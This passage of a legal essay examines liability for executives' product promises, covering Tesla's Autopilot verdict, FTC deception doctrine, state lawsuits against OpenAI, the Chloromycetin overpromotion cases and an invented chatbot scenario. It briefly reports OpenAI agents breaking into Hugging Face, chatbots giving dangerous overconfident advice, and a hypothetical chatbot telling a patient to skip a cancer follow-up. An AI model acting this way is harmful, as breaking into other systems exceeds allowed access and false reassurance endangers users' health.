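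Tesla also objects that Musk's words misled the jury. Bloom had excluded statements that were clearly about the future or fully self-driving cars, and had allowed those about Autopilot in general. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' lawyers ignored that distinction and built their closing argument around Musk, whom they accused of promising functions that didn't exist. Tesla adds that Musk had warned that Autopilot did not account for traffic lights or stop signs. Some of his statements, such as the one about sleeping, were plainly predictions, but an ordinary listener may confuse a prediction with a description when the same man makes both about the same car and Tesla is regularly updating its software.

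### Banner and the punitive damages

Tesla's best legal argument rests on another Florida case, *Tesla v. Banner*, over a fatal 2019 crash of a Model 3 north of Miami. In 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, let the plaintiff seek punitive damages. He found that Musk's public statements "had a significant effect on the belief about the capabilities of the products", according to a Reuters report relayed by Carlist. In 2025 a Florida appeal court reversed that decision. By Tesla's account, the court held that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings, so Florida law did not allow punitive damages.

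The two cases are very similar. In both, the plaintiffs said Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched drivers with a camera, warned them better and advertised the system more honestly. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts have compared to the recklessness needed for manslaughter. A federal court hearing a Florida claim must generally follow Florida's appeal courts.

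Bloom distinguished *Banner* on two grounds. The question in *Banner* was whether the plaintiff could add a request for punitive damages to the complaint. Her own case also included evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, and she saw none in *Banner*. Tesla replies that the *Banner* plaintiff had already gathered evidence by then, and that evidence too weak to justify adding the request is also too weak to justify an award. The second point is right only if the evidence in the two cases was equivalent, which is the main issue for the $200 million in punitive damages. *Banner* does not settle whether Tesla owes the other $42.6 million, because the appeal court considered only punitive damages.

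### How far the verdict was about Musk

The jury didn't indicate which theory of defect had persuaded it, so nobody can say how much Musk's statements contributed to the verdict. Bloom had dismissed the misrepresentation claim before the trial, so the verdict is not a finding that Musk lied. According to Tesla, Bloom also ruled at the close of evidence that Musk's statements could not support punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them and they had not caused the crash. Tesla suspects that the jury punished it for them anyway, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had urged jurors to give the company a wake-up call about its choice of words.

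Cummings instead told the press that the punitive damages were for Tesla's "cover up" of crash data, which the plaintiffs had raised throughout the trial. A Tesla technician had testified that the company's legal team wrote an affidavit he signed about the data. Tesla says that it made a mistake and that before the trial Bloom had found no bad faith, but Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case. Cummings was guessing at the jurors' motives, as Tesla was. But if the jurors believed there was a cover-up, they had a reason to punish Tesla unrelated to Musk's promises.

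The case does establish, for now, that a chief executive's promises can count against a company's warnings even when the user never heard the promises. In an earlier California suit over a driver's death in 2018, before a different judge, Tesla tried to keep Musk's statements out by arguing that it could not authenticate clips of him because they might be deepfakes. Fortune (2023) reported that Judge Pennypacker sharply criticised the idea that fame made Musk's public statements "immune". Tesla settled that case just before the trial.

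In December 2025 a federal appeal court read Musk's words more favourably, rejecting a suit by investors who said he had misled them about Autopilot. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) quotes the judges' view that, "fairly considered", he had said only that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it. Bloom had understood him to say that Teslas on Autopilot were safer than human drivers. The appeal judges took into account Tesla's statement that the system needed a fully attentive driver, whereas Bloom considered what an average car buyer might believe.

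The verdict doesn't seem to have made Musk more careful. He told drivers they could text four months after it.

### The appeal

On 20 February 2026 Bloom upheld the whole award. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858).

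Business groups backed Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company can't deserve punitive damages when the jury mainly blamed the driver. But the share of fault measures who contributed more to the crash, and a minor contributor can still have acted recklessly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also objects to the finding of liability, which it says would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending.

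The court could also reduce the award without overturning it. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, but Tesla argues that the cap applies to its own share. It also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here. If the court accepted one of the arguments that Tesla made to Bloom and left the compensatory damages alone, the company would owe roughly the following:

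| Outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages, as in *Banner* | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |

Tesla would owe nothing if the court found that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. If it found instead that Bloom should have kept Musk's statements from the jury, it could order a new trial without them.

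## Can a disclaimer cure a misleading promise?

The Benavides jury reached its verdict six years after the crash and never indicated how much Musk's statements had mattered. Regulators can act on such statements sooner under consumer protection law, because they have to show that the promise was likely to mislead, not that a particular buyer heard it, believed it and came to harm.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". States have similar laws, which Florida and Texas, among others, have used against OpenAI.

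### The test for deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement and repeated it in its 2016 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or buy.

A claim can mislead people without being a lie, and a seller can make it by implication. When the implication isn't obvious, the FTC may want outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers would infer the claim. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. For example, an executive might deceive people by recommending a chatbot for reading blood tests without mentioning how often it misreads them.

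In a footnote to the 1983 statement, the FTC explained that a claim can be deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers." It set no percentage, but in a 1973 case about Firestone's "Safe Tire" advertising, a federal appeals court accepted 10 to 15% of buyers as enough. The German survey in which 7% of drivers thought a Tesla could drive itself falls a little short of that. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would take it. Its example was terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. A company that presents a cancer patient at a launch event should probably expect its claims to reach other cancer patients.

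Materiality is rarely in doubt when the promise concerns medicine or driving. According to the legal reference work *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, the FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the seller intended to imply it, or if it significantly involves health or safety. The seller can try to rebut the presumption, but for xAI that would mean arguing that Grok's accuracy in reading X-rays matters little to patients.

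### When fine print works

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable consumer takes from it. A company can therefore deceive people using only true sentences if it prints the reassuring ones in large type and the qualifications at the bottom.

Fine print often fails to correct a misleading claim because people don't read it. The FTC noted in 1983 that many consumers only glance at a headline, so accurate text underneath may not correct it. It added that pro forma disclaimers "may not cure otherwise deceptive messages or practices". If a seller attracts a customer with a deceptive claim, the seller may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. Corrections may therefore not protect a company if they are in an owner's manual or in terms of use that customers see after they have decided to sign up.

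A disclaimer can still work if it is prominent and unambiguous, and if it qualifies the claim instead of contradicting it. The FTC tells companies in its online advertising guidance that a disclosure can limit a claim but cannot cure a false one. In "ChatGPT can help you understand your biopsy report, but your doctor should make the decisions", the second clause limits the first, and a listener can tell what the product is for. But if a chief executive says "You can text while the car drives" and the manual forbids handheld devices, the manual contradicts the claim. Customers can't act on both, and are likely to prefer the chief executive's version.

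Altman's remarks at the Federal Reserve conference about ChatGPT's skill as a diagnostician do fairly well by this standard, because he stated the caution as clearly as the boast. But most reports of a speech shorten it, and their headlines are more likely to include the boast than the caution.

ChatGPT's label warning of mistakes is harder to judge. People see it when they read the answers, even after they have forgotten the launch event. But it is so general that it would also be true of a good doctor, and therefore doesn't correct the specific belief that ChatGPT can diagnose an illness. Similarly, Tesla's warnings about responsibility didn't correct George McGee's belief that his car would stop for a parked vehicle.

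### Puffery

Sellers are allowed to exaggerate if the exaggeration is obvious. In the 1983 statement, the FTC said it would generally not pursue puffery, meaning claims that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Courts tend to ask whether anyone could measure the claim and prove it false.

Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. But Papa John's, the chain that used it, had also run advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with those of its rival Pizza Hut, and the court found that these gave the slogan a misleading factual meaning. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

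Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". On its own, the phrase could well be puffery, because nobody would take it literally and there is no agreed test of what a doctorate in an unspecified subject enables a person to do. But OpenAI promoted GPT-5 for health questions at the same launch, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the expertise included medicine. The phrase then becomes a claim about the quality of its medical advice, which researchers can measure.

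Musk's claim that Grok was "already quite accurate" at reading scans doesn't specify how accurate, but it describes a specific task, and he made it while asking people to send in their X-rays. "I haven't seen it be wrong yet" is harder to call misleading, because it literally reports Musk's own experience and might be true. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone unless listeners reasonably take them as implied statements of fact. Someone deciding whether to trust Grok with their blood results would probably take Musk to mean that it doesn't make mistakes.

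His answer about texting, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", isn't puffery, because a driver had asked whether the car allowed a specific use and the head of the company that makes it said yes, with a condition. Short, plain answers like this carry more legal risk than grand claims because they can be proved wrong quickly, in this case within a single drive. A claim like "AI will cure diseases" is almost impossible to disprove this year.

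A seller needs a reasonable basis before making a claim that counts as factual. OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent surpassed humans "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks is strong but may be lawful, because it refers to a particular kind of task and OpenAI can defend it by producing the results.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

The FTC has applied these rules to an AI product that was supposed to do a professional's job. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its work.

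DoNotPay settled. An order that became final in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

The order binds the company, but DoNotPay did not admit the allegations and no judge ruled on them after a trial. The order is therefore better evidence of what the FTC objects to than of what a court would find. The FTC treated "robot lawyer" as a factual comparison with a lawyer, although the phrase could pass for a joke. It was enough for the FTC to allege that DoNotPay had no good grounds for suggesting that the robot was equal to a human lawyer, without showing that it was worse.

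OpenAI is in a better position than DoNotPay was, because it tests its models extensively and publishes many of the results. But a high score on written medical questions only partly supports a promise of expert help. Patients leave things out and misunderstand answers, and a test that supplies all the relevant facts doesn't measure how much those problems matter.

### Posts, interviews and commercial speech

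A regulator's power to act on an executive's statement depends partly on whether the statement is commercial speech. The US Constitution protects commercial speech less than political opinion, and doesn't protect it at all when it is misleading. Executives might therefore object that an interview or a post on X is not an advertisement.

The FTC (2016) cites its 1988 decision about R. J. Reynolds in a footnote to its policy on disguised advertising. The tobacco company had paid newspapers to print what looked like an opinion piece on smoking and heart disease. An administrative law judge treated the piece as protected opinion and dismissed the case. The FTC revived the case because a company that pays to discuss the health effects of its own product, and profits if readers feel reassured, may well be advertising.

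California's Supreme Court went further in 2002. Nike had defended the conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. The court held that these statements could be commercial speech because Nike was a business making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

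Musk's invitation to submit X-rays to Grok would almost certainly count under either approach, because he named a product that his company sold and told people how to use it. His answer about texting is only slightly less clear. He was replying to a question, but the question was about how to use a Tesla. Altman's comments at the Federal Reserve are harder to classify, since he was discussing the future of work and medicine with policymakers and his own product came up as an example. His statement that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" is an opinion about the role of companies in society, and no regulator should be able to punish it. His promise of erotica in December, however, which he made in an earlier post, is a statement about a forthcoming product.

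If the definition of advertising covered every remark about a product, lawyers would vet every interview, and the public would learn less about what AI executives think. However, executives who mention a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths are less likely to fail the deception test, and that kind of candour is the most worth protecting.

### When the executive pays

In cases brought by the FTC, courts can issue an order against an executive only if the executive took part directly in the company's deception or had the authority to control it. To make the executive pay, the FTC must generally also show that the executive knew the claims were false, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected the truth and avoided finding out.

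POM Wonderful, a juice company, advertised that its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC's 2013 order covered the company's owners and its president, Matthew Tupper. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015, including the part about Tupper, who had edited advertising copy and managed the marketing team day to day.

Executives who write their own posts have taken part more directly than Tupper did. If a post is deceptive commercial speech, the executive who wrote it can hardly attribute it to someone else. Even so, regulators often pursue only the company. The FTC did not name the founder, Joshua Browder, in its case against DoNotPay, and California did not name Musk in its case over Tesla's marketing.

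### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, so it can threaten a carmaker's business in a way few consumer agencies can. In its *Accusation* (2022), the DMV charged Tesla with misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

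Tesla denied hiding anything and said it had told buyers that they "cannot fully rely" on either system, according to Business Insider's *A California judge rules that Tesla misled consumers*. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. The DMV argued that the disclosures contradicted the misleading claims and therefore didn't cure the violation. In June 2024 Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case and said that the charges, if true, raised a serious safety issue, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

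After five days of hearings in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed a decision that November. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that both names were misleading and broke state law, because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and still could not.

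The finding on "Full Self-Driving Capability" is easy to understand because the disclosure contradicts the name's claim that the car can drive itself. Tesla has a better argument for "Autopilot", since a pilot who switches on an aircraft's autopilot is still supposed to supervise it. But the test depends on what the word suggests to car buyers, most of whom aren't pilots, and Tesla had used it beside a sentence about the driver having nothing to do.

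The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days each. The DMV instead permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" before the suspension of its dealer licence would begin.

Tesla had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its charges. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The DMV later announced the result under the title *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. The findings went against Tesla, but it never had to close its showrooms.

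The new name moves the disclaimer from the fine print to the headline. The phrase is still odd, since a car that fully drives itself shouldn't need a supervisor, but a buyer who reads it at least knows the promise has a limit. The change couldn't control what Musk said, though. On 4 December, twelve days before the DMV announced its decision, he told drivers that they could text while using Full Self-Driving. The case concerned Tesla's written marketing, mainly on its website, so the decision doesn't settle whether his answer was deceptive too.

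### Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in what its attorney general called the first such lawsuit by a state, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*. The suit's allegations have not been proven. Many concern children, suicides and mass shootings, but one argument concerns uses that OpenAI promoted.

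Florida's *Complaint* (2026) begins that argument with the advertisements. OpenAI showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, fix cars and write self-care plans. Its social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare. The phrase about Ph.D. experts came from Altman. Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. This is an argument about net impression, and the label in the app would not cure an advertisement that omits the warning.

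Florida then argues that ChatGPT is unreliable. It cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors. It also cites lawyers whom courts had fined for citing invented cases, and a user whom ChatGPT assured, "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant). The state further alleges that OpenAI and Altman promoted ChatGPT in a way that led users to believe it could diagnose medical conditions, and that OpenAI knew Americans were using it to manage their health care.

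The weakest step in this chain is from the promotion to the belief. Florida doesn't identify anyone who saw an advertisement and then relied on ChatGPT for a diagnosis. Its main example is Sam Nelson, the Texan whose mother has sued OpenAI over his overdose, but the complaint doesn't allege that he saw OpenAI's health promotion. People may well have started asking ChatGPT about their symptoms because it was free and always answered.

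Florida also cites a study in which people who used AI misdiagnosed conditions about as often as people who worked alone. If that is right, it undermines OpenAI's promise of expert help, but it also suggests that ChatGPT did these users little harm on average. Florida's stronger evidence is an example from the research in which two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

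The complaint has ten counts. Four fall under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and cover unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and the collection of children's data. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance.

The promises about health and other tasks matter most to the deceptive-practices count. Florida's courts define deception in nearly the same words as the FTC, so the state can win without finding a patient who believed an advertisement. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely represented ChatGPT as capable of complex tasks while knowing that its answers were often wrong. The fraud count, which doesn't include Altman, is narrower. It rests on OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and the state alleges that consumers relied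 on that statement.

Altman is a defendant in the other nine counts. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Most of the case against him is about how he ran the company, and the Ph.D. phrase is almost the only example of him promoting ChatGPT's abilities. His remark about ChatGPT diagnosing better than most doctors is much closer to a medical promise, but it isn't in the complaint, perhaps because it came with a warning.

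Each wilful violation of the trade practices act can cost up to $10,000. "Wilful" is a lower bar than it sounds, because it includes cases where the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted advertisements and found 20 deceptive ones, the maximum would be

20 × $10,000 = $200,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it counted users, and a million Floridians had seen those advertisements, the maximum would be

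1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion

Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. No court is likely to impose the second figure, but the possibility gives the state leverage in a settlement. The FTC, by contrast, usually cannot get civil penalties for a company's first deceptive claim.

### The other states

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states point to OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit, to the age rating of its app, and to its pledge, which they say it didn't keep, to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

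The states also argue that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", citing dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. This smaller part of their case is the one that concerns uses OpenAI has encouraged, and a general claim of reliability is harder to disprove than a promise about reading scans. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits to an $18 billion settlement that Meta had reached over children's safety. That settlement may explain why the states put children and safety first.

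Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month under its own consumer protection laws. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. California followed on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the suit concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

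| Plaintiff | Date of suit | Uses that OpenAI promoted | General safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June 2026 | Health, finance, business and household tasks | Children, suicide, violence, rushed testing |
| Eight states | 14 October 2026 | Reliability in general, with medical and tax advice as examples | The main charge, especially for children |
| Texas | October 2026 | Harmful advice, which may include promoted uses | Addictiveness to children |
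| California | 16 November 2026 | Not the focus | Agents that attacked another company |

None of these cases therefore centres on an executive's invitation to use ChatGPT in a particular way. Even if the states win, the judgments may clarify what a company can say about safety more than what it can say its product will do.

### OpenAI's answers and the rulings so far

OpenAI's first move in the Florida case was to take it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The company argued that the suit raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state's data-collection count relies on a federal children's privacy law, though Florida insists that it makes no federal claim. In September the federal court sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s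 Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the state's argument that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The attorney general, James Uthmeier, added that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Florida's case against Altman thus uses his public calls for caution as well as his praise of the product. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

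OpenAI has given a fuller legal answer in three private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's courts agreed, the state would probably lose its defective design count and perhaps its failure-to-warn count. The argument wouldn't help OpenAI against the deception count, because Florida's trade practices act covers the advertising of "any good or service".

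## When is a company liable for a use it both invited and forbade?

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product matters more to injured users than to state attorneys general. A state can act because a promise was likely to mislead people, but a user who wants compensation has to show that the company's wrong caused their own injury. American courts developed most of the ways to show this in cases about products like cars, ladders and drugs.

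State law governs these claims, so the details vary by state. Judges often borrow from the Restatements, which are summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

### Four routes to compensation

In a failure-to-warn claim, the user argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger, had no reason to think users would realise it, and didn't take reasonable care to tell them. An executive's invitation helps show that the company expected the use, and may undermine any warning the company gave. The user doesn't need to have relied on the invitation, but generally has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

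A design defect claim concerns the product itself. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, while others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Makers are expected to design for foreseeable misuse, such as someone standing on a chair. A company can hardly call a use unforeseeable after its chief executive has recommended it. This claim, too, does not require the user to have heard the recommendation.

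Breach of express warranty is a contract claim. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller creates a warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "guarantee" or intend to give one, but opinion or praise alone isn't enough. Courts disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on the statement. The code's official commentary says that buyers don't have to prove reliance, and some courts presume it if the buyer knew of the statement, while others require evidence. A buyer who never heard the statement will usually lose.

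Under section 2-316, a disclaimer has no effect where it can't reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty. A clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement is a better defence, because it may keep an executive's earlier post out of the contract.

The remaining basis for liability is misrepresentation. Under section 402B of the Second Restatement, a seller that misstates an important fact about a product to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement. This applies even if the seller made the mistake innocently or the consumer bought the product from someone else. Section 9 of the Third Restatement, on product liability, covers fraudulent, negligent and innocent misstatements made in connection with a sale. It refers to harm "caused by the misrepresentation", which in practice normally means that someone acted on it. Neither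 section requires the product to be defective.

In a 1975 California case, a 13-year-old boy had hit himself on the head while using a golf training device labeled "Completely safe ball will not hit player". The state's Supreme Court held the seller liable for misrepresentation and breach of express warranty, among other things. Executives' claims about chatbots are seldom as easy to disprove as the claim on that label.

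### The Chloromycetin cases

Courts have also held that a company can promote a product so heavily that its warnings lose their legal effect. This doctrine, called overpromotion, comes from lawsuits over Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that the drug company Parke-Davis introduced in 1949. It worked against many infections, and doctors valued it for serious ones such as typhoid. But in a small number of patients it stopped the bone marrow from making blood cells, a condition called aplastic anaemia that was often fatal.

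The US Food and Drug Administration investigated in 1952 and let the drug stay on sale with a warning. Parke-Davis had to warn doctors that the drug was linked to blood disorders, and tell them to test patients' blood during prolonged or intermittent use and not to prescribe it for minor infections. The company complied and also wrote to 200,000 doctors about the danger.

In 1958 a California doctor, John Wolf, prescribed Chloromycetin to Carney Love for a sore gum and then for bronchitis. She received 96 capsules in all, and he ordered no blood tests. By the following spring she had aplastic anaemia. A jury awarded her $334,046 against Wolf and the drug's maker, Parke-Davis, and both appealed.

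By one estimate, Parke-Davis had put warnings about Chloromycetin before the medical profession at least 85 million times, and Wolf knew of the danger, so the company seemed to have a strong defence. But Justice Pierce recounted in *Love v. Wolf* in 1964 that it also employed 600 or 700 salesmen, known as detail men, to visit doctors, and told them to say that the government had cleared the drug "with no restrictions on the number or the range of diseases". Its advertisements described side effects as infrequent and usually mild. In 1961 Chloromycetin brought in $68 million of the company's $190 million in sales, far more than typhoid and a few other serious infections could explain. Wolf testified that the salesmen and the example of his colleagues had partly influenced him.

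Pierce held that if overpromotion induces a doctor to disregard a warning, the warning is "withdrawn or cancelled". But he said Parke-Davis would not be liable, however negligent its promotion, if the promotion had not caused Wolf to overprescribe.

Love still lost her award, because Pierce ordered a new trial over her lawyer's misconduct, which included calling opposing counsel an idiot and implying, without evidence, that Parke-Davis had bribed an official. A second jury also found the company liable. The 1967 opinion in *Love v. Wolf* concluded that similar evidence at the retrial justified a finding that overpromotion had caused Wolf to overprescribe.

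The next case concerned Mary Ann Incollingo, a small girl in Philadelphia who died in 1962. Her paediatrician, Domenico Cucinotta, had prescribed Chloromycetin three times for throat infections. He had read the warnings and denied that the salesmen had influenced him. Her mother's doctor, Samuel Levin, then authorised at least two refills by telephone without examining the child. Levin knew of the printed warning but said that the salesmen had played it down.

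A jury awarded $215,000 against both doctors and Parke-Davis, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the award in *Incollingo v. Ewing*. Justice Pomeroy (1971) wrote for the court that the jury should decide whether the company's sales effort had "cancelled out" its printed warnings. He accepted that the company had not materially influenced Cucinotta, so the verdict against it depended on its influence on Levin. Levin remained liable too, because the court would not let a qualified doctor "so easily turn himself into a dupe".

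Pomeroy added a second ground, which didn't depend on what the salesmen had told either doctor. If a company knows that people widely disregard its warning and leaves it unchanged, a jury may find the warning inadequate. One expert thought that 75 to 80% of Philadelphia doctors would have prescribed the drug for the girl's condition, which he considered trivial.

The third patient, Phyllis Stevens, was 38 when she had lung surgery in California in 1964. Her surgeon, A. J. Beland, prescribed Chloromycetin six times, and she died on December 25, 1965. By then Parke-Davis had handed out calendars and rulers with the drug's name on them and run full-page advertisements that didn't mention its dangers. The 1962 edition of a standard reference book for doctors had described the drug with no warning.

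Beland's testimony helped the company, because he said he had known of the danger and couldn't recall any specific information from Parke-Davis. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co*, Justice Sullivan (1973) nevertheless held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the jury could infer that the campaign had influenced him, consciously or not. Drug salesmen had visited him, he read journals that carried the advertisements, and another doctor testified that the promotion had affected how the profession prescribed. Even if Beland knew the risk, the company could be liable, because his mistake was the foreseeable and "indeed, the desired result" of its campaign. The court reinstated the jury's full $400,000 award, which the trial judge had tried to cut to about $65,000.

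### From doctors to users

Prescription drug makers generally have to warn the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. All three cases therefore depended on whether the promotion had influenced a doctor. A chatbot's user, however, receives both the executive's promise and the company's warning directly.

The doctrine is still relevant despite this difference. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the Third Restatement requires drug companies to warn consumers directly when consumers can get a drug without a doctor's personal involvement, though it adds that Pennsylvania's appellate courts have not adopted this rule. If salesmen can persuade a doctor to disregard a warning, a chief executive can presumably persuade someone without medical training to do the same. The company also can't blame a professional for disregarding the warning, because no professional was involved.

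Evidence that the user saw the invitation is harder to find, though. Parke-Davis sent salesmen to doctors across the country for years, so a jury could reasonably assume that they had reached Beland. It couldn't assume that an ordinary ChatGPT user had seen a particular post on X or watched a conference speech. A single post is also a much smaller effort than a national sales campaign. Musk's repeated invitations to use Grok for medical questions are closer to such a campaign, but a plaintiff would still need some evidence of having seen them.

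Chatbot warnings may also be too vague for the doctrine to matter much. Parke-Davis's warning named a disease and recommended a test, so its salesmen had something specific to undermine. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes contains little that a promise could undermine, so an injured user may do better to argue that the warning was inadequate from the start.

Pomeroy's second ground is easier to apply, because it depends on what the company knew about users in general. OpenAI knows that huge numbers of people ask ChatGPT about their health, but someone can ask and still see a doctor. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence that OpenAI knew many users were relying on the answers instead of getting medical care.

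A chatbot can also undermine its own warning by reassuring a patient who is deciding whether to see a doctor, whereas Parke-Davis needed salesmen to reassure doctors. Scott Winters's suit rests on the chatbot's reassurance, since he doesn't claim to have heard any executive's promise.

### An invented case

Suppose the chief executive of a company called Halden posts that its chatbot "finds tumours as reliably as a radiologist" and asks people to upload their scans. Halden's terms forbid users from relying on the chatbot for diagnosis, and a line below the chat box reads "Halden can make mistakes".

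Anna reads the post, buys a subscription and, before a follow-up appointment, uploads a chest scan from her hospital. The chatbot replies that it sees no sign of cancer and that she can skip the appointment. She cancels it. Nine months later, doctors find a tumour that was visible on the scan and has since grown. She has treatment, but the cancer returns. Her losses come to $1 million.

On every route, Anna must show that the delay made a difference. Say that this cancer returns in 20% of patients who get prompt treatment and in 50% of those who wait nine months. The share of recurrences among late patients that the delay explains is

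(50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60%

That share is more than half, so she can argue that the delay probably caused hers. If waiting had raised the risk only to 30%, the share would be (30 − 20) ÷ 30, or about 33%, and she would have much more trouble making that argument. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but mainly in malpractice cases against doctors.

If Anna sues for failure to warn, Halden will point to its terms and the line below the chat box. She can answer that neither gave the rate at which the chatbot misses tumours, and that she disregarded both because of the chief executive's post. If she never opened the terms, she can't easily complain about their wording, but she can argue that Halden put the warning in the wrong place. She would have seen a sentence in the chatbot's answer, such as "this system misses one tumour in four", just before she cancelled the appointment.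 She has a good chance if the jury believes she would have acted on it.

To claim a design defect, Anna needs a safer alternative design. The obvious one is a chatbot trained to describe the scan without giving an all-clear and to tell users to keep their appointments. Halden might reply that this would make the chatbot less useful or cause needless worry. But the chatbot could still explain scans, so these drawbacks look small next to the harm from a missed tumour. This is probably her best claim if the court treats the chatbot as a product.

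*Express warranty.* The post describes what the chatbot does, and Anna read it before she paid. The ban on relying on the chatbot contradicts that description, so it shouldn't cancel the warranty. But the code applies to goods, and a court may decide that a software subscription doesn't count as goods. If Anna had used a free version, there might have been no sale.

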